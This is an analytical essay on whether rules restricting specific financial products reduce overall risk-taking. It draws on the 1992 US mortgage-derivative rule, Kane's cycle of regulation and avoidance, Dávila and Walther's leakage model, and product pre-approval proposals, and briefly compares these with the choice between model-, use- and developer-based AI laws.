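# Whether Rules on Specific Products Control Overall Risk-Taking, in Finance and in AI

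## Product rules, institution rules and the meaning of controlling risk

Financial regulation is the laws and supervision governments use to try to keep banks, funds and markets from harming their customers and the wider economy. A regulator worried about a risk can restrict the product that carries it, for instance by forbidding banks to hold a certain kind of security. Or the regulator can constrain the firm instead, for instance by making its owners put up more of their own money, making it publish its holdings, or sending in examiners. People have long disagreed about how much product rules achieve. A firm that earns money by taking risk can often take it in another form, and a ban then changes what the firm buys without much changing how much it could lose.

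US regulators ran into this problem in the 1990s. In February 1992 they told banks, savings institutions and credit unions to keep "high risk" mortgage derivatives out of their investment portfolios, with narrow exceptions. A mortgage derivative is a security cut from the payments on a pool of home loans. Government-sponsored enterprises backed most of them, so buyers had little reason to fear default, but the regulators thought many buyers had overlooked the risk from interest rates. When rates move, homeowners repay earlier or later than expected, and the security's price can change sharply. A security counted as high risk if its average life exceeded ten years, if a shift of three percentage points in all interest rates would lengthen that life by more than four years or shorten it by more than six, or if the same shift would move its price by more than 17 percent.

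Six years later the regulators dropped the rule. They explained why in *Supervisory Policy Statement on Investment Securities and End-User Derivatives Activities* (1998), published by the FFIEC, the council through which the federal agencies act jointly. The rule had kept institutions out of many mortgage derivatives on which other investors lost heavily. But because it covered only mortgage derivatives, it also gave institutions an incentive to buy other securities with complicated cash flows, often with much the same price sensitivity. The agencies gave the example of structured notes, which are bonds whose payments follow a formula tied to interest rates or some other index. They also suspected that a pass/fail test on single securities had removed some institutions' incentive to analyse their whole portfolios. From then on they asked for risk management across the entire institution,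 though FFIEC (1998) cautioned in a press release that dropping the rule did not mean the securities it had classed as high-risk were suitable.

It is hard to say how much of the structured-note boom came from the 1992 rule. American Banker's *Regulators warn banks about buying 'safe' notes* reports Merrill Lynch figures showing issuance of $18 billion in 1990, $50 billion in 1992 and $86 billion in 1993, so some of the growth may well predate the rule. Banks also held only 15 percent of the $55.9 billion of notes outstanding from one of the largest issuers, the Federal Home Loan Bank system. Still, one bank lost a quarter of its capital on structured notes, and another, which had put 10 percent of its assets into them, narrowly avoided failure. The regulators offered their account of the switch as a judgement and did not compare the institutions under the rule with similar investors outside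 it.

### The terms

The 1992 rule was a product rule, meaning a rule that bans, limits or requires approval of a particular financial instrument or activity. An institution rule applies to a whole firm because of a characteristic such as its size or spending. For example, regulators require extra capital from the world's most systemically important banks. Much of the literature uses the terms activity-based and entity-based regulation instead. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022), a paper by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, sorts rules by what they constrain: an activity-based rule constrains one activity taken alone, and an entity-based rule constrains the combination of activities inside a firm. By this definition, a cap on the size of a home loan relative to the value of the house is activity-based even if it binds only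 banks. The paper adds that a cap binding only banks leaves other lenders free to exceed it.

A capital requirement sets the minimum share of a bank's assets that its owners' money must fund, and that money absorbs losses first. With a 6 percent requirement, a bank with $100 million of assets needs $6 million from its owners. A transparency rule requires a firm to disclose risks or practices to the public, investors or a regulator. In 1997, for example, the US agencies proposed that banks report their holdings of any security whose price would move by more than a set amount when interest rates changed.

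Regulatory arbitrage means restructuring an activity so that a lighter rule applies while its economic substance barely changes, as when a bank swaps a barred mortgage security for a structured note that would lose just as much. Leakage is the part of a restricted activity that reappears in a product, firm or country the rule does not cover. If a rule makes banks cut risky lending by $10 billion and nonbank lenders (firms that lend without taking insured deposits, outside most bank rules) add $4 billion, then 40 percent has leaked. The International Monetary Fund's *Effective Shadow Banking Regulation Must Cover Activities and Entities* (2014) uses a grid of firms and activities to show two of the routes. An activity can move to a type of firm the rule does not cover, or firms can switch to a different activity with a similar economic outcome. Business can also go abroad. Greenspan (1995),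 testifying as chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, warned that some dealers might move offshore if customers found it easier to sue them over losses.

Misaligned incentives and systemic risk explain why anyone regulates risk. Incentives are misaligned when those who choose a risk keep the gains while others bear part of the losses. This happens at a bank if shareholders collect the profits from a successful gamble but taxpayers rescue the depositors when the gamble fails. Systemic risk is the risk that losses spread and impair the whole financial system, as they did in 2008, when trouble at a few investment banks made lenders afraid of all of them.

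### Three tests of success

The claim that a product rule worked can mean that the firms under the rule hold less of the restricted product (the product test), that those firms have become less likely to fail (the firm test), or that the financial system has become less likely to suffer a damaging chain of losses (the system test). People often switch between these meanings, partly because the product test is much easier to apply.

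A hypothetical bank shows how much the answers can differ. It has $100 million of assets, including $10 million of a mortgage security that yields 7 percent and $10 million of Treasury bills that yield 4 percent. A new rule bars the mortgage security. The closest substitute is a structured note that yields 6 percent and, like the mortgage security, would lose 20 percent of its value if interest rates jumped. To earn as much as before, the bank has to buy $15 million of the notes, partly by selling $5 million of its Treasury bills. A lightly regulated fund buys the bank's mortgage securities with $1 million of its own money and $9 million borrowed from other banks.

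| $ million | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bank: loans | 80 | 80 |
| Bank: barred mortgage security | 10 | 0 |
| Bank: structured notes | 0 | 15 |
| Bank: Treasury bills | 10 | 5 |
| Bank: deposits | 94 | 94 |
| Bank: owners' capital | 6 | 6 |
| Bank: yearly income from securities and bills | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Bank: loss if interest rates jump | 2 | 3 |
| Bank: capital left after the jump | 4 | 3 |
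| Fund: barred mortgage security | 0 | 10 |
| Fund: loss if interest rates jump | 0 | 2 |
| Loss that reaches the fund's lenders | 0 | 1 |

The rule passes the product test, since the bank's holding falls to zero. It fails the firm test, because the bank now loses half of its capital, instead of a third, from the same jump in interest rates. It also fails the system test, because the fund loses twice its own money and collapses, and other banks take a loss they would otherwise have avoided. A plain 6 percent capital requirement would not have caught either failure, because the bank meets it exactly both before and after the rule.

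These numbers were chosen to give a bad result, and modest changes reverse it. If the notes fell by less than about 13 percent, the bank would end up safer than it started. If the buyer of the old securities were a pension fund with no debts, the $2 million loss would hurt its members but wouldn't cause a lender to fail. The result depends on how much of the substitute the firm buys, how risky the substitute is, and who ends up with the original product. The bank's holdings of the barred security don't show any of these.

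The firm test can also mislead, because supervisors usually observe a ratio and infer the risk from it. Duchin and Sosyura (2014), in *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, studied US banks that took government aid in the 2008 crisis. The banks shifted into riskier loans and securities, mostly within the same regulatory asset class, so their capital ratios improved while their volatility and default risk rose. Making each firm safer also does not necessarily make the system safer. Borio and colleagues give the example of mutual funds that must hold a minimum of liquid assets. The requirement protects each fund's investors, but in a panic it leads the funds to hoard cash or sell assets, which worsens market swings.

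### The main positions

Sceptics of product rules argue that risk-taking depends on incentives. Greenspan told the Senate in January 1995, after Orange County in California had gone bankrupt, that it would be "a serious mistake" to single out derivatives for special treatment, because market participants would shift into less efficient instruments (*Derivatives still safe, Fed says*, The Independent). The invented bank did this when it needed $15 million of notes to replace the income from $10 million of mortgage securities. Kane (2011), in *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation*, describes a cycle in which a rule prompts avoidance and lobbying, regulators respond after a long delay and often only because of a crisis, and the new rule prompts more of the same. His argument also applies to capital requirements, since he thinks banks respond to those by raising their risk, setting aside too little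 for bad loans and hiding losses. His remedy is to make bankers and officials answer to taxpayers for the losses they shift onto them.

Other people think some products are harmful in themselves and that regulators should bar them regardless of the effect on total risk. If a product does harm by misleading its buyers, reducing its use is already a gain, and the product test is the right one to apply. The disagreement with the sceptics depends largely on why firms buy the product. A bank that wants the risk will look for a substitute, while one that misread the risk doesn't need to. The 1992 rule was based on the idea that banks had misread it. Later events complicate both views, because many buyers of structured notes seem to have misread those too, drawn by a triple-A rating that covered default risk but not interest-rate risk, so the mistake had moved to a new product. According to American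 Banker, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, eventually warned that some kinds of structured note were also unsuitable for most of them.

A more modest defence of product rules is that they can be useful even if some of the risk moves elsewhere. If a rule removes $10 million of risk from banks and $4 million reappears elsewhere, the rule has still helped, provided the $4 million has not moved somewhere more dangerous. Dávila and Walther (2021) formalise this view in *Corrective Regulation with Imperfect Instruments*. They show that when regulators cannot reach every firm or activity, the best available policy depends on how strongly the unregulated part responds. Evasion alone therefore does not settle whether a rule is worth having, though the amount of evasion might.

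Some writers want several kinds of rule at once. Borio and colleagues favour product rules where an activity such as payments could break down even though the firms behind it stay solvent, and institution rules where the danger is that a firm fails because of how its activities combine. They put institution rules at the core of financial stability policy because the second kind of danger includes heavy borrowing and funding long-term loans with deposits that can be withdrawn at short notice. They also recommend using both kinds of rule together, for example loan-to-value limits on mortgages and capital requirements for the banks that make them. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also mixed the two. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Dismantling Nonbank SIFI Regulation Is a Serious Mistake* (2018), the act let a new council place individual nonbank firms under Federal Reserve supervision and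 recommend limits on an activity to the existing regulators, who could decline. Supporters of a mixture disagree on the proportions. *Fintech regulation*, a Bank for International Settlements paper on technology companies that offer financial services, argues for relying more on institution rules, which are also called entity-based rules, than regulators now do.

### The same choice in AI law

Lawmakers who want to limit the dangers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems also have to decide whether a law should apply to capabilities, models, uses or developers. A rule on capabilities might cover help with cyberattacks. California's SB 1047, a bill vetoed in 2024, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that such a threshold is appealing because training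 compute is fairly easy to measure and, for a given type of model, tracks what the model can do. Texas's HB 1709 of 2025 applied to uses, and would have required impact assessments wherever an AI system materially affected someone's access to jobs, insurance, banking or similar services. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) draws on the example of finance to argue for relying mainly on rules for developers, while keeping some role for the other kinds. Legislatures are already making these choices, and *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, counts three US states with safety statutes for frontier AI. As in banking, the worry is that a developer may be able to reach the same dangerous ability with a model, or through a use, that the law does not describe.

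### Why the kinds of evidence need separate treatment

No single kind of evidence is enough for all three tests. Economic models can show when leakage should be large and when a leaky rule is still worth having, but the answer depends on magnitudes that have to be estimated from data. Case histories cover whole markets over decades, but it is hard to isolate a rule's effect in them. In the structured-note case, for example, the market was growing for several reasons at once. Natural experiments isolate the effect better by comparing firms or markets subject to a rule with similar ones outside it, before and after the rule takes effect, but they cover less. A study that follows only the restricted bank can provide good evidence for the firm test, but it will miss whatever the bank's former customers did next. Measuring the effect on the system requires following the risk to the firms that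 took it on. The same questions apply to capital and transparency rules, because the sceptics' argument applies to them too. The record for AI is much shorter, and lessons from banking apply only to the extent that developers can substitute one model or method for another as easily as a bank can swap one bond for another.

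## Economic models of how firms respond when one product is restricted

In the spring of 1976 the US Congress was considering several proposals to steer credit towards favoured borrowers. One would have rewarded banks and savings institutions for holding mortgages on low- and middle-income housing, and another would have set up a public corporation to make subsidised loans for energy projects. That April the economist Edward Kane argued against the whole approach in a lecture at Ohio State University. The published version, *Good Intentions and Unintended Evil* (1977), calls the approach selective credit allocation, meaning techniques that get lenders and borrowers to discriminate in ways politicians approve of and the market would not produce. Some of these techniques were rules on specific products. Margin requirements limit how much an investor may borrow against shares, and in the 1940s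 and early 1950s the Federal Reserve set minimum down payments and maximum repayment periods for home and consumer loans.

Kane objected to rules that require people to act against their own interest, because he expected people to find a way around them. He did not object in principle to taxes and subsidies, which change what people want to do.

### Kane's cycle of rule and avoidance

The cycle begins when borrowers who have lost out, such as home buyers when credit is tight, ask the government to step in. Politicians have good reason to agree. A restriction shows voters that they are acting, and its costs fall on the public as wasted effort, so they never appear in the federal budget. But the restriction also stops lenders from doing things they would like to do, and anyone who finds a way around it keeps the profit. Few people know how at first, but over the following years the methods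 improve and spread. Kane expected firms to win this contest because their employees outnumber the civil servants and have far more at stake. Officials tend to blame early failures on drafting or enforcement. They extend the rule to the substitutes, and firms look for ways around the extended rule.

In 2011 Kane called this cycle the regulatory dialectic, after the philosopher Hegel, with the rule as thesis, avoidance as antithesis and the revised rule as synthesis.

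The 1977 paper also describes a "balloon principle", by which forbidding one transaction moves demand into related ones, much as squeezing one part of a balloon pushes air into the other parts. Under Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, demand moved from the regulated market for liquor on medical prescription to bootleggers. Credit moves even more easily, because a lender sees the collateral and the stated purpose of a loan but not what the borrower would have done without it. Suppose someone has $50,000 in savings and wants a $50,000 lorry and $50,000 of shares. If the law forbids borrowing to buy shares, they can borrow for the lorry and spend their savings on the shares. Kane cited econometric studies in which subsidies to mortgage lending by savings and loan associations had almost no long-run effect on the housing stock, and he interpreted the history of interest-rate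 ceilings on deposits similarly.

He was less sure about short-lived controls, which he thought needed judging case by case. He left room for openly temporary rules in response to urgent national problems, but officials would have to keep measuring the results and end any rule whose continuing benefits no longer exceeded its continuing costs. To see why timing matters so much in his argument, suppose a new rule prevents $10 million of harm a year and costs $4 million a year to run and comply with. If leakage starts at zero and rises by 20 percentage points a year, and the activity that leaks is as harmful as before, the rule produces a net benefit for three years, breaks even in the fourth and does net harm from the fifth. Repealing it at the end of the third or fourth year leaves a net gain of $12 million.

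### What would count against Kane's account

If Kane is right, the restricted product should shrink after a rule takes effect while close substitutes grow, and the substitutes should grow faster as knowledge of them spreads. Regulators would have to keep widening the rule, and firms would avoid it sooner where avoidance is cheap. Kane used this point in 2011 to explain why the financial crisis was most severe in financial centres and other high-income countries. Banks there could trade a wide range of opaque instruments at low cost, and their creditors allowed them a lot of leeway in their accounts.

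It would be evidence against his argument if firms' total exposure to the risk fell after a rule was introduced and stayed down for years, without a substitute growing or regulators repeatedly extending the rule. The evidence would be especially strong if firms could have made large profits by avoiding the rule.

Kane's account is hard to refute in practice because he allowed the cycle to end in so many ways. He explains a tightened rule as a response to early failure, a repealed rule as one whose costs have become obvious to ordinary voters, and a rule that survives with little effect as one with well-placed supporters. Someone who looks for a substitute and finds none can always suspect that it is hidden. A proper test requires stating in advance how much of the restricted risk should return and by when, and Kane gave no general figure for either. His examples were also mostly controls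 that he thought had failed, so they can't show how often controls fail.

Restricting a product reduces demand because avoiding the restriction costs money, and some people who would have bought the product at the old price won't pay the new one. The balloon comparison is therefore misleading, since squeezing a balloon doesn't change the amount of air in it. Kane noted that bootleg liquor was often poor and sometimes dangerous. Its existence is little evidence of whether Americans drank less in total, or by how much.

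Official figures can also be inconclusive. In September 1974 a council of leading bankers that advises the Federal Reserve issued guidelines discouraging speculative loans, and the Fed then surveyed banks twice about the effects. According to Kane, most banks claimed not to approve loans for speculative purposes, and none reported that the share of such loans had grown significantly. But banks decide for themselves which loans to call speculative, and the questions were leading. The survey is therefore weak evidence about whether the guidelines restrained speculative lending, and no evidence about how much risk the banks were taking. By February 1976 the Fed's chairman called the guidelines dormant.

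### Why a bank's owners look for another gamble

Kane assumed that regulated firms would want to get around a rule. Limited liability gives the owners of a bank with insured deposits a reason to do so, since they can lose only what they put in.

Suppose a bank has 95 of insured deposits, on which it pays no interest, and 5 of its owners' money. It can buy a safe asset that will pay 102, or take a gamble that pays 120 or 80 with equal odds. The gamble is the worse investment because it pays only 100 on average. With the safe asset, the owners have 7 left after repaying the depositors. With the gamble, they have 25 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, or 12.5 on average. They prefer the gamble because the insurer pays the depositors the missing 15 when it fails.

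Suppose a regulator bans that gamble, and the closest remaining gamble pays 118 or 82. The owners get 23 or nothing, an average of 11.5, so they still prefer it to the safe asset. They would judge the same choices differently if they had put in 25 and taken only 75 from depositors.

| Owners' money | Investment | Owners if it goes well | Owners if it goes badly | Owners' average | Insurer's average loss |
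|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Safe asset, pays 102 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | Gamble, pays 120 or 80 | 25 | 0 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | Gamble, pays 118 or 82 | 23 | 0 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| 25 | Safe asset, pays 102 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| 25 | Gamble, pays 120 or 80 | 45 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 25 | Gamble, pays 118 or 82 | 43 | 7 | 25 | 0 |

The ban cuts the insurer's average loss slightly, from 7.5 to 6.5. The extra capital helps much more, because owners with 25 at stake bear the whole loss themselves and choose safety without anyone having to identify the dangerous product.

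A ban can still work here if it is broad enough. Consider all gambles that pay 100 plus or minus some swing with equal odds. If a bad result would wipe the owners out, they do better on average with the gamble than with the safe asset when the swing is larger than their own stake plus 4. Owners with 5 at stake therefore want any gamble with a swing above 9. If the wildest gamble left after the ban pays 108 or 92, they average 6.5 from it, which is less than the 7 they get from the safe asset, so they buy the safe asset. The ban in the table fails because it leaves a close substitute available. A capital requirement can also fail if a wild enough gamble remains. Owners with 25 at stake will turn down any swing below 29, but a gamble that pays 130 or 70 gives them 27.5 on average, against 27 from the safe asset. A regulator who required 25 of capital and also banned the few most extreme gambles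 would lead owners to choose the safe asset, which neither rule would achieve alone.

The example assumes that the owners care only about averages and that failure costs them nothing beyond their stake. If a surviving bank could expect future profits worth more than 11, owners with only 5 at stake would choose the safe asset, because the gamble would put those profits at risk half the time. Charging the owners the insurer's average loss of 7.5 whenever they took the first gamble would also deter them, since it would leave them only 5 on average. The example also assumes that the capital is real, but a bank that understates its losses can report 25 when it has much less. Incentives are worst at a bank that is nearly bust. With 1 of the owners' money left, the safe asset gives them 3 and the first gamble gives them 10.5 on average. Kane used the term "gambling for resurrection" for what such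 firms do when governments keep bailing them out.

### Rebuilding a banned position from permitted ones

In the table, the substitute was slightly less attractive to the owners than the banned gamble. Derivatives can sometimes remove that difference, because they let a firm reproduce the exact payoff of a product it is not allowed to own.

A call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price, the strike, on a given date. A put option is the right to sell at the strike. Suppose a share costs 100, pays no dividend, and has one-year call and put options with a strike of 100, and the interest rate is 5 percent. A bank that is not allowed to own the share can buy the call, sell the put, and deposit 95.24, which will grow to 100 by the end of the year.

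| Share price after a year | Call the bank bought | Put the bank sold | Deposit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 30 | 0 | 100 | 130 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 70 | 0 | −30 | 100 | 70 |

The package is worth the same as the share whatever happens, so it should cost the same today. If it cost 98, traders could buy it, sell the share for 100 and keep the 2, and they would go on doing so until the two prices were equal. The call minus the put must therefore cost 100 minus 95.24, or 4.76. This relation is called put-call parity.

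The same relation applies to other bans. If a rule bans the call, a firm can replicate it by buying the share and the put and borrowing 95.24. If a rule bans lending at interest, someone can buy the share, buy the put and sell the call. That combination costs 95.24 and pays exactly 100 at the end of the year whatever the share price, which makes it a loan at 5 percent with no stated interest.

Trading costs and collateral demands limit this in practice. A bank that hopes to earn an extra 1 on the share won't build a replica that costs an extra 1.50. The bank that sold the put will also owe 30 if the share falls to 70, so the buyer of the put will want collateral, and more of it as the price drops. The deposit can serve as collateral, but only if the bank keeps it in place. A bank that skips the deposit gets the gains and losses on 100 of shares for 4.76 up front, and if the share ends the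 year at 90, it owes 10 on top of the 4.76 it has already spent. The replica can therefore be riskier than the banned product, and collateral demands may do more than the ban to limit that risk.

Thin markets are probably the biggest obstacle. Options on widely traded shares are easy to find for standard expiry dates and strike prices, but nobody quotes a put on a one-off mortgage security or a loan to a private company. A dealer willing to write one will charge for the difficulty of hedging it. The bank also bears the risk that the seller of the call can't pay.

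A regulator can cover replicas by defining the rule in terms of exposure, so that buying a call and selling a put counts as holding the share. This does not stop a bank from moving to a different gamble with similar volatility, because no formula connects that gamble to the share.

A ban that firms can avoid at a cost behaves roughly like a tax on the exposure. If the cheapest legal replica of 100 of shares costs 101.50, the ban acts like a 1.5% tax. Some firms will pay it and others will give up the exposure. The remaining question is how high such a tax should be when firms can avoid it on part of their activity.

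### A formula for rules that leak

Dávila and Walther model these responses for regulation in general, treating every rule as a tax on some decision or as a quantity limit with the same effect. Their June 2024 draft applies the model to US mortgage lending.

The National Bureau of Economic Research published Dávila and Walther's working paper, and its page for the paper listed no journal version as of September 2026.

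Each decision in the model, such as how much a bank lends, does some harm to other people that the decision-maker ignores. Call the harm from one more unit δ, and the tax on one more unit τ. The difference between them, τ minus δ, is the wedge, written ω. A negative wedge means that the tax is smaller than the harm, so there is too much of the activity. A positive wedge means that the rule is stricter than the harm justifies. When a regulator changes one tax, people adjust many decisions, and the effect on welfare W is the sum of those adjustments, each multiplied by its wedge:

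$$\frac{dW}{d\tau}=\sum_i \frac{dx_i}{d\tau}\,(\tau_i-\delta_i)$$

Here x is the amount of each activity. A rule change helps if it reduces activities that are taxed too lightly or increases those that are taxed too heavily. If the regulator could tax every activity, it would do best to set each tax equal to the harm that activity causes. All the wedges would then be zero, and nobody would need to know how strongly firms respond.

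Responses start to matter once some activities are out of reach. Write R for the activity the regulator can tax freely and U for the one it can't. The best tax on R is then

$$\tau_R=\delta_R+\left(-\frac{dx_R}{d\tau_R}\right)^{-1}\frac{dx_U}{d\tau_R}\,\omega_U$$

This is equation 8 in the paper, which also covers many activities at once. The two middle terms together give the leakage rate, which is the amount of U that appears for each unit of R that disappears. If U is untaxed, its wedge is minus the harm it does. The best tax on R is then the harm from R, minus the leakage rate times the harm from U.

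Suppose a unit of either activity does 10 of harm and 40 percent of any reduction in R moves to U. The best tax on R is then 6, the 10 of harm avoided by stopping a unit of R minus the 4 of harm added through U. This tax stops only the units worth less than 6 to the firms doing them. Stopping a unit worth exactly 6 would avoid 10 of harm, but lose the 6 it was worth and create 4 of harm elsewhere, for no net gain. A stricter rule would reduce R further but do damage on balance. When U is a substitute for R, the rule should therefore be weaker than the harm from R alone would suggest, and how much weaker depends on how harmful U is. If a unit of U did 25 of harm, the best tax on R would be zero, and if it did more, the regulator ought to encourage R to draw people away from U.

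Some activities are complements, meaning that reducing one also reduces the other. If cutting R by one unit also cuts U by 0.4 units, the same calculation gives a best tax of 14, because the tax now also reduces a harm that the regulator can't reach directly. Bank borrowing and lending are plausibly complements, since a tighter limit on borrowing makes each loan less profitable and so leads the bank to lend less.

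In these terms, Kane predicted that the leakage rate would rise over time. If it rose from 10 percent in the first year to 70 percent some years later, the best tax in the example would fall from 9 to 3. It would reach zero only if everything leaked into something equally harmful. This restatement gives Kane's critics and supporters something to measure, but it also weakens his conclusion, since he tended to treat growing avoidance as a case for abolition. However, the formula leaves out costs he cared about, such as the lawyers and administrators on both sides. Dávila and Walther do consider regulation that becomes more expensive as it gets stricter, and the best rule is milder in that case too.

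The model also covers rules that must treat different activities alike, such as one that puts a whole class of securities in a single category. The best single tax is the average harm, weighted by how strongly each activity responds to the tax. Suppose one security causes harm of 10 per unit and another causes harm of 2, and a small increase in the tax makes firms drop three units of the more harmful security for each unit of the milder one. In the simplest version of the model, where the regulator controls nothing else, the tax should be 8. A broad category is less precise than separate rules, and is most useful when firms respond mainly by dropping the worst products in it.

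### How much mortgage lending moved to nonbanks

US regulators tightened the rules on banks after 2008. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*, found that nonbank lenders' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. They compared parts of the country that were affected to different degrees by four changes, including higher capital requirements and a wave of mortgage lawsuits. In an earlier version (2017), they reported that banks pulled back where they faced more constraints and that nonbanks partly filled the gaps. They attributed roughly 60 percent of nonbank growth to regulation and 30 percent to technology.

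Dávila and Walther convert that study's county-level estimates into leakage rates. The estimates compare counties where bank capital ratios rose by different amounts between 2008 and 2015. Because capital ratios can change for reasons unrelated to regulators, the comparison relies on differences in how hard the 2007–08 crisis hit each county's banks, which affected how much those banks later had to tighten. This works only if the crisis didn't also change demand for nonbank loans in ways the study's control variables miss.

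Raising banks' required capital by one percentage point of assets cuts their mortgage lending by 5.36 percent and raises nonbank lending by 3.99 percent. Dávila and Walther assume in this calculation that banks and nonbanks each have half of the market. If each sector lends $100 billion, banks cut $5.4 billion and nonbanks add $4.0 billion, so total lending falls by $1.4 billion. Leakage, the share of the banks' cut that nonbanks replace, is about 74 percent.

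That is a lot, but a rule with 74 percent leakage can still be worth tightening. Write h for the harm from a unit of bank lending that current rules fail to correct, and λ for the harm from nonbank lending as a multiple of h. Write g for any harm from bank borrowing that current rules also fail to correct. With equal market shares, the gain from a slight tightening, per dollar of total lending, is proportional to

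$$(5.36-3.99\lambda)\,h+g$$

If the rules on bank borrowing are already right, g is zero and the tightening helps as long as λ is below about 1.34, so nonbank loans can be up to about a third more harmful than bank loans before leakage cancels the benefit. This agrees with the cases that Dávila and Walther plot. If banks are lending too much, tightening generally helps when nonbank lending does no harm or the same harm as bank lending. When nonbank lending does one and a half times the harm, tightening generally hurts unless banks are also borrowing well beyond what is desirable, which in the expression above means that g exceeds 0.62 times h.

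The conclusion probably survives if nonbanks have 57 percent of the market, as they do in a later part of the paper. The two percentage responses were calculated assuming equal market shares, and recalculating them with 57 percent lowers the limit on λ from 1.34 to about 1.3. Using 57 percent without recalculating the responses would lower the limit to about 1.01 and almost eliminate the $1.4 billion fall in lending.

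The size of the responses is less certain than their ratio. To convert the county estimates, the paper's appendix divides by the standard deviation of capital ratios across counties, printed as 0.004135. With that number, the appendix's formulas give responses of about 53 and 40 percent, ten times the published ones, so either the printed deviation or the published responses must be wrong. The limit of 1.34 hardly changes, because it depends only on the ratio of the two responses. If the larger responses were right, though, any benefit from lower bank borrowing would matter much less relative to the movement of loans.

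The calculation also assumes that nonbanks don't borrow more for each dollar they lend when banks face tighter rules. Nonbanks report much less to the authorities than banks do, so evidence is scarce. Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Which Banks are (Over) Levered?*, assembled data on how nonbanks fund themselves, and Dávila and Walther cite work by the same team that found no clear trend in nonbank borrowing between 2011 and 2017. This is weak evidence that tighter bank rules had no effect, since other forces could have offset it. Dávila and Walther therefore reran the calculation assuming that extra nonbank borrowing cancelled up to 60 percent of the direct benefit, and their conclusions didn't change much.

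### How far leakage should weaken the rule

These estimates show whether a small tightening would help. Finding the best level for the rule also requires knowing the harms. Dávila and Walther build a fuller model in which lending can do harm in three ways. Taxpayers may have to pay for bailouts, forced sales push down the price of everyone's assets, and banks underestimate the chance of a crisis. In the model, banks expect one crisis every 33 years, while the regulator expects one every 20.

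If the regulator could tax both borrowing and lending at banks and nonbanks, the best tax on bank borrowing would be 0.704 percent. If it could tax borrowing at both but lending at neither, the best tax on bank borrowing would rise to 0.729 percent, because a bank that borrows less also lends less. If it could tax only bank borrowing, which is closest to the present system, the best tax would fall to 0.643 percent. That is only about 9 percent below the ideal 0.704 percent, even though lending elsewhere replaces most of the lost bank lending, because the tax still directly reduces bank borrowing and the shift in lending doesn't undo that benefit.

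These figures depend on harms that nobody has observed directly. In the model, a unit of nonbank lending is almost exactly as harmful as a unit of bank lending. The true harm could be lower, since nonbanks have no insured deposits and, in the model, borrow 79 cents for each dollar of assets, compared with 86 cents at banks. It could also be higher, because nonbanks fund new mortgages with short-term credit lines until they can sell the loans, and they are in trouble if that credit becomes unavailable. Leakage estimates alone can't settle this, because they count loans and don't measure what happens when the loans go bad.

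The model also gives a value for extending a rule to activity that has escaped it, a step Kane expected regulators to keep taking. Extending the rule reduces the escaped activity, but some of it moves back to the activity already under the rule. That activity is deliberately taxed lightly because of the earlier leakage, so the return flow does some harm. If 40 percent leaks in each direction, the gain from starting to extend the rule is 16 percent smaller than it first appears. At 74 percent, it is about 55 percent smaller. In both cases extension still helps before counting its costs, a more favourable view of re-regulation than Kane's. In the mortgage model, almost all of the gain from bringing nonbanks under the rule comes from reducing their borrowing.

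A capital requirement is an institution rule, so the mortgage figures measure leakage from one kind of firm to another, not how much a bank would shift between products after a ban on one of them. The formula also applies to that case, but researchers would have to estimate the response for the particular products, and it could be much larger or smaller than 74 percent. The response may also depend heavily on the period. Online lenders were improving quickly in the years that Buchak and colleagues studied, and banks that tightened when their rivals had less to offer might have lost less business to them. A later paper by Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, first titled *The Limits of Shadow Banks*, found that changes in capital requirements had much smaller effects on lending than disruptions in the market where lenders sell their mortgages, once the model allowed for how banks and nonbanks respond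 to each other.

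## Arguments for banning or pre-approving financial products

In eighteenth-century England, people bought life insurance on politicians and celebrities they had no connection with, and collected if the person died. Parliament passed the Life Assurance Act of 1774 to stop this. Under the principle behind the Act, known as the insurable interest doctrine, a person may insure only against an event that would cause them a loss. A wife could insure her husband's life, for example, because she would lose his income. The doctrine still applies in US insurance law.

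The insurable interest doctrine, an early product rule, bars people from insuring against losses they would not suffer. The case for it holds even if every insurer is solvent and every buyer understands the contract. Insurance pays out when the buyer has just lost something, so it makes the buyer's income steadier. Two people who bet on a stranger's death have no loss to offset. The bet makes both their incomes less certain, and whatever one wins the other loses. Most people would suffer more from losing $10,000 than they would benefit from gaining it, so on average the bet leaves them worse off.

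The doctrine is hard to apply more widely because the same contract can be insurance for one person and a bet for another. A farmer who sells his crop in advance at a fixed price protects himself against a fall in prices, but two gamblers could sign an identical contract. To tell the difference, a judge has to know what else the parties own. *An FDA for Financial Innovation* (Weyl and Posner, 2012) argues that US courts, which had a separate rule against enforcing wagers, went wrong by looking for bad faith or an intention to gamble instead of examining the parties' finances.

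### A test for new products

Posner and Weyl propose an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has to approve new medicines before companies can sell them in the United States. Anyone who invented a financial product would have to apply, and the agency would approve the product if it expected people to use it more for hedging than for speculation. The published version, Posner and Weyl (2015), also titled *An FDA for Financial Innovation*, calls these two uses insurance and gambling.

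The agency would first identify who would lose money from the event that triggers the payout, and estimate how much better the product would protect them than the next-best alternative. It would then estimate the demand from gamblers, a group in which Weyl and Posner include people who disagree about the future, firms getting around a regulation or a tax, and traders who exploit investors' crude habits, such as buying anything with a triple-A rating. If the result was unclear, the agency would also consider whether the product helped finance real businesses, whether it merely sped up trading, and whether outsiders could learn anything useful from its price.

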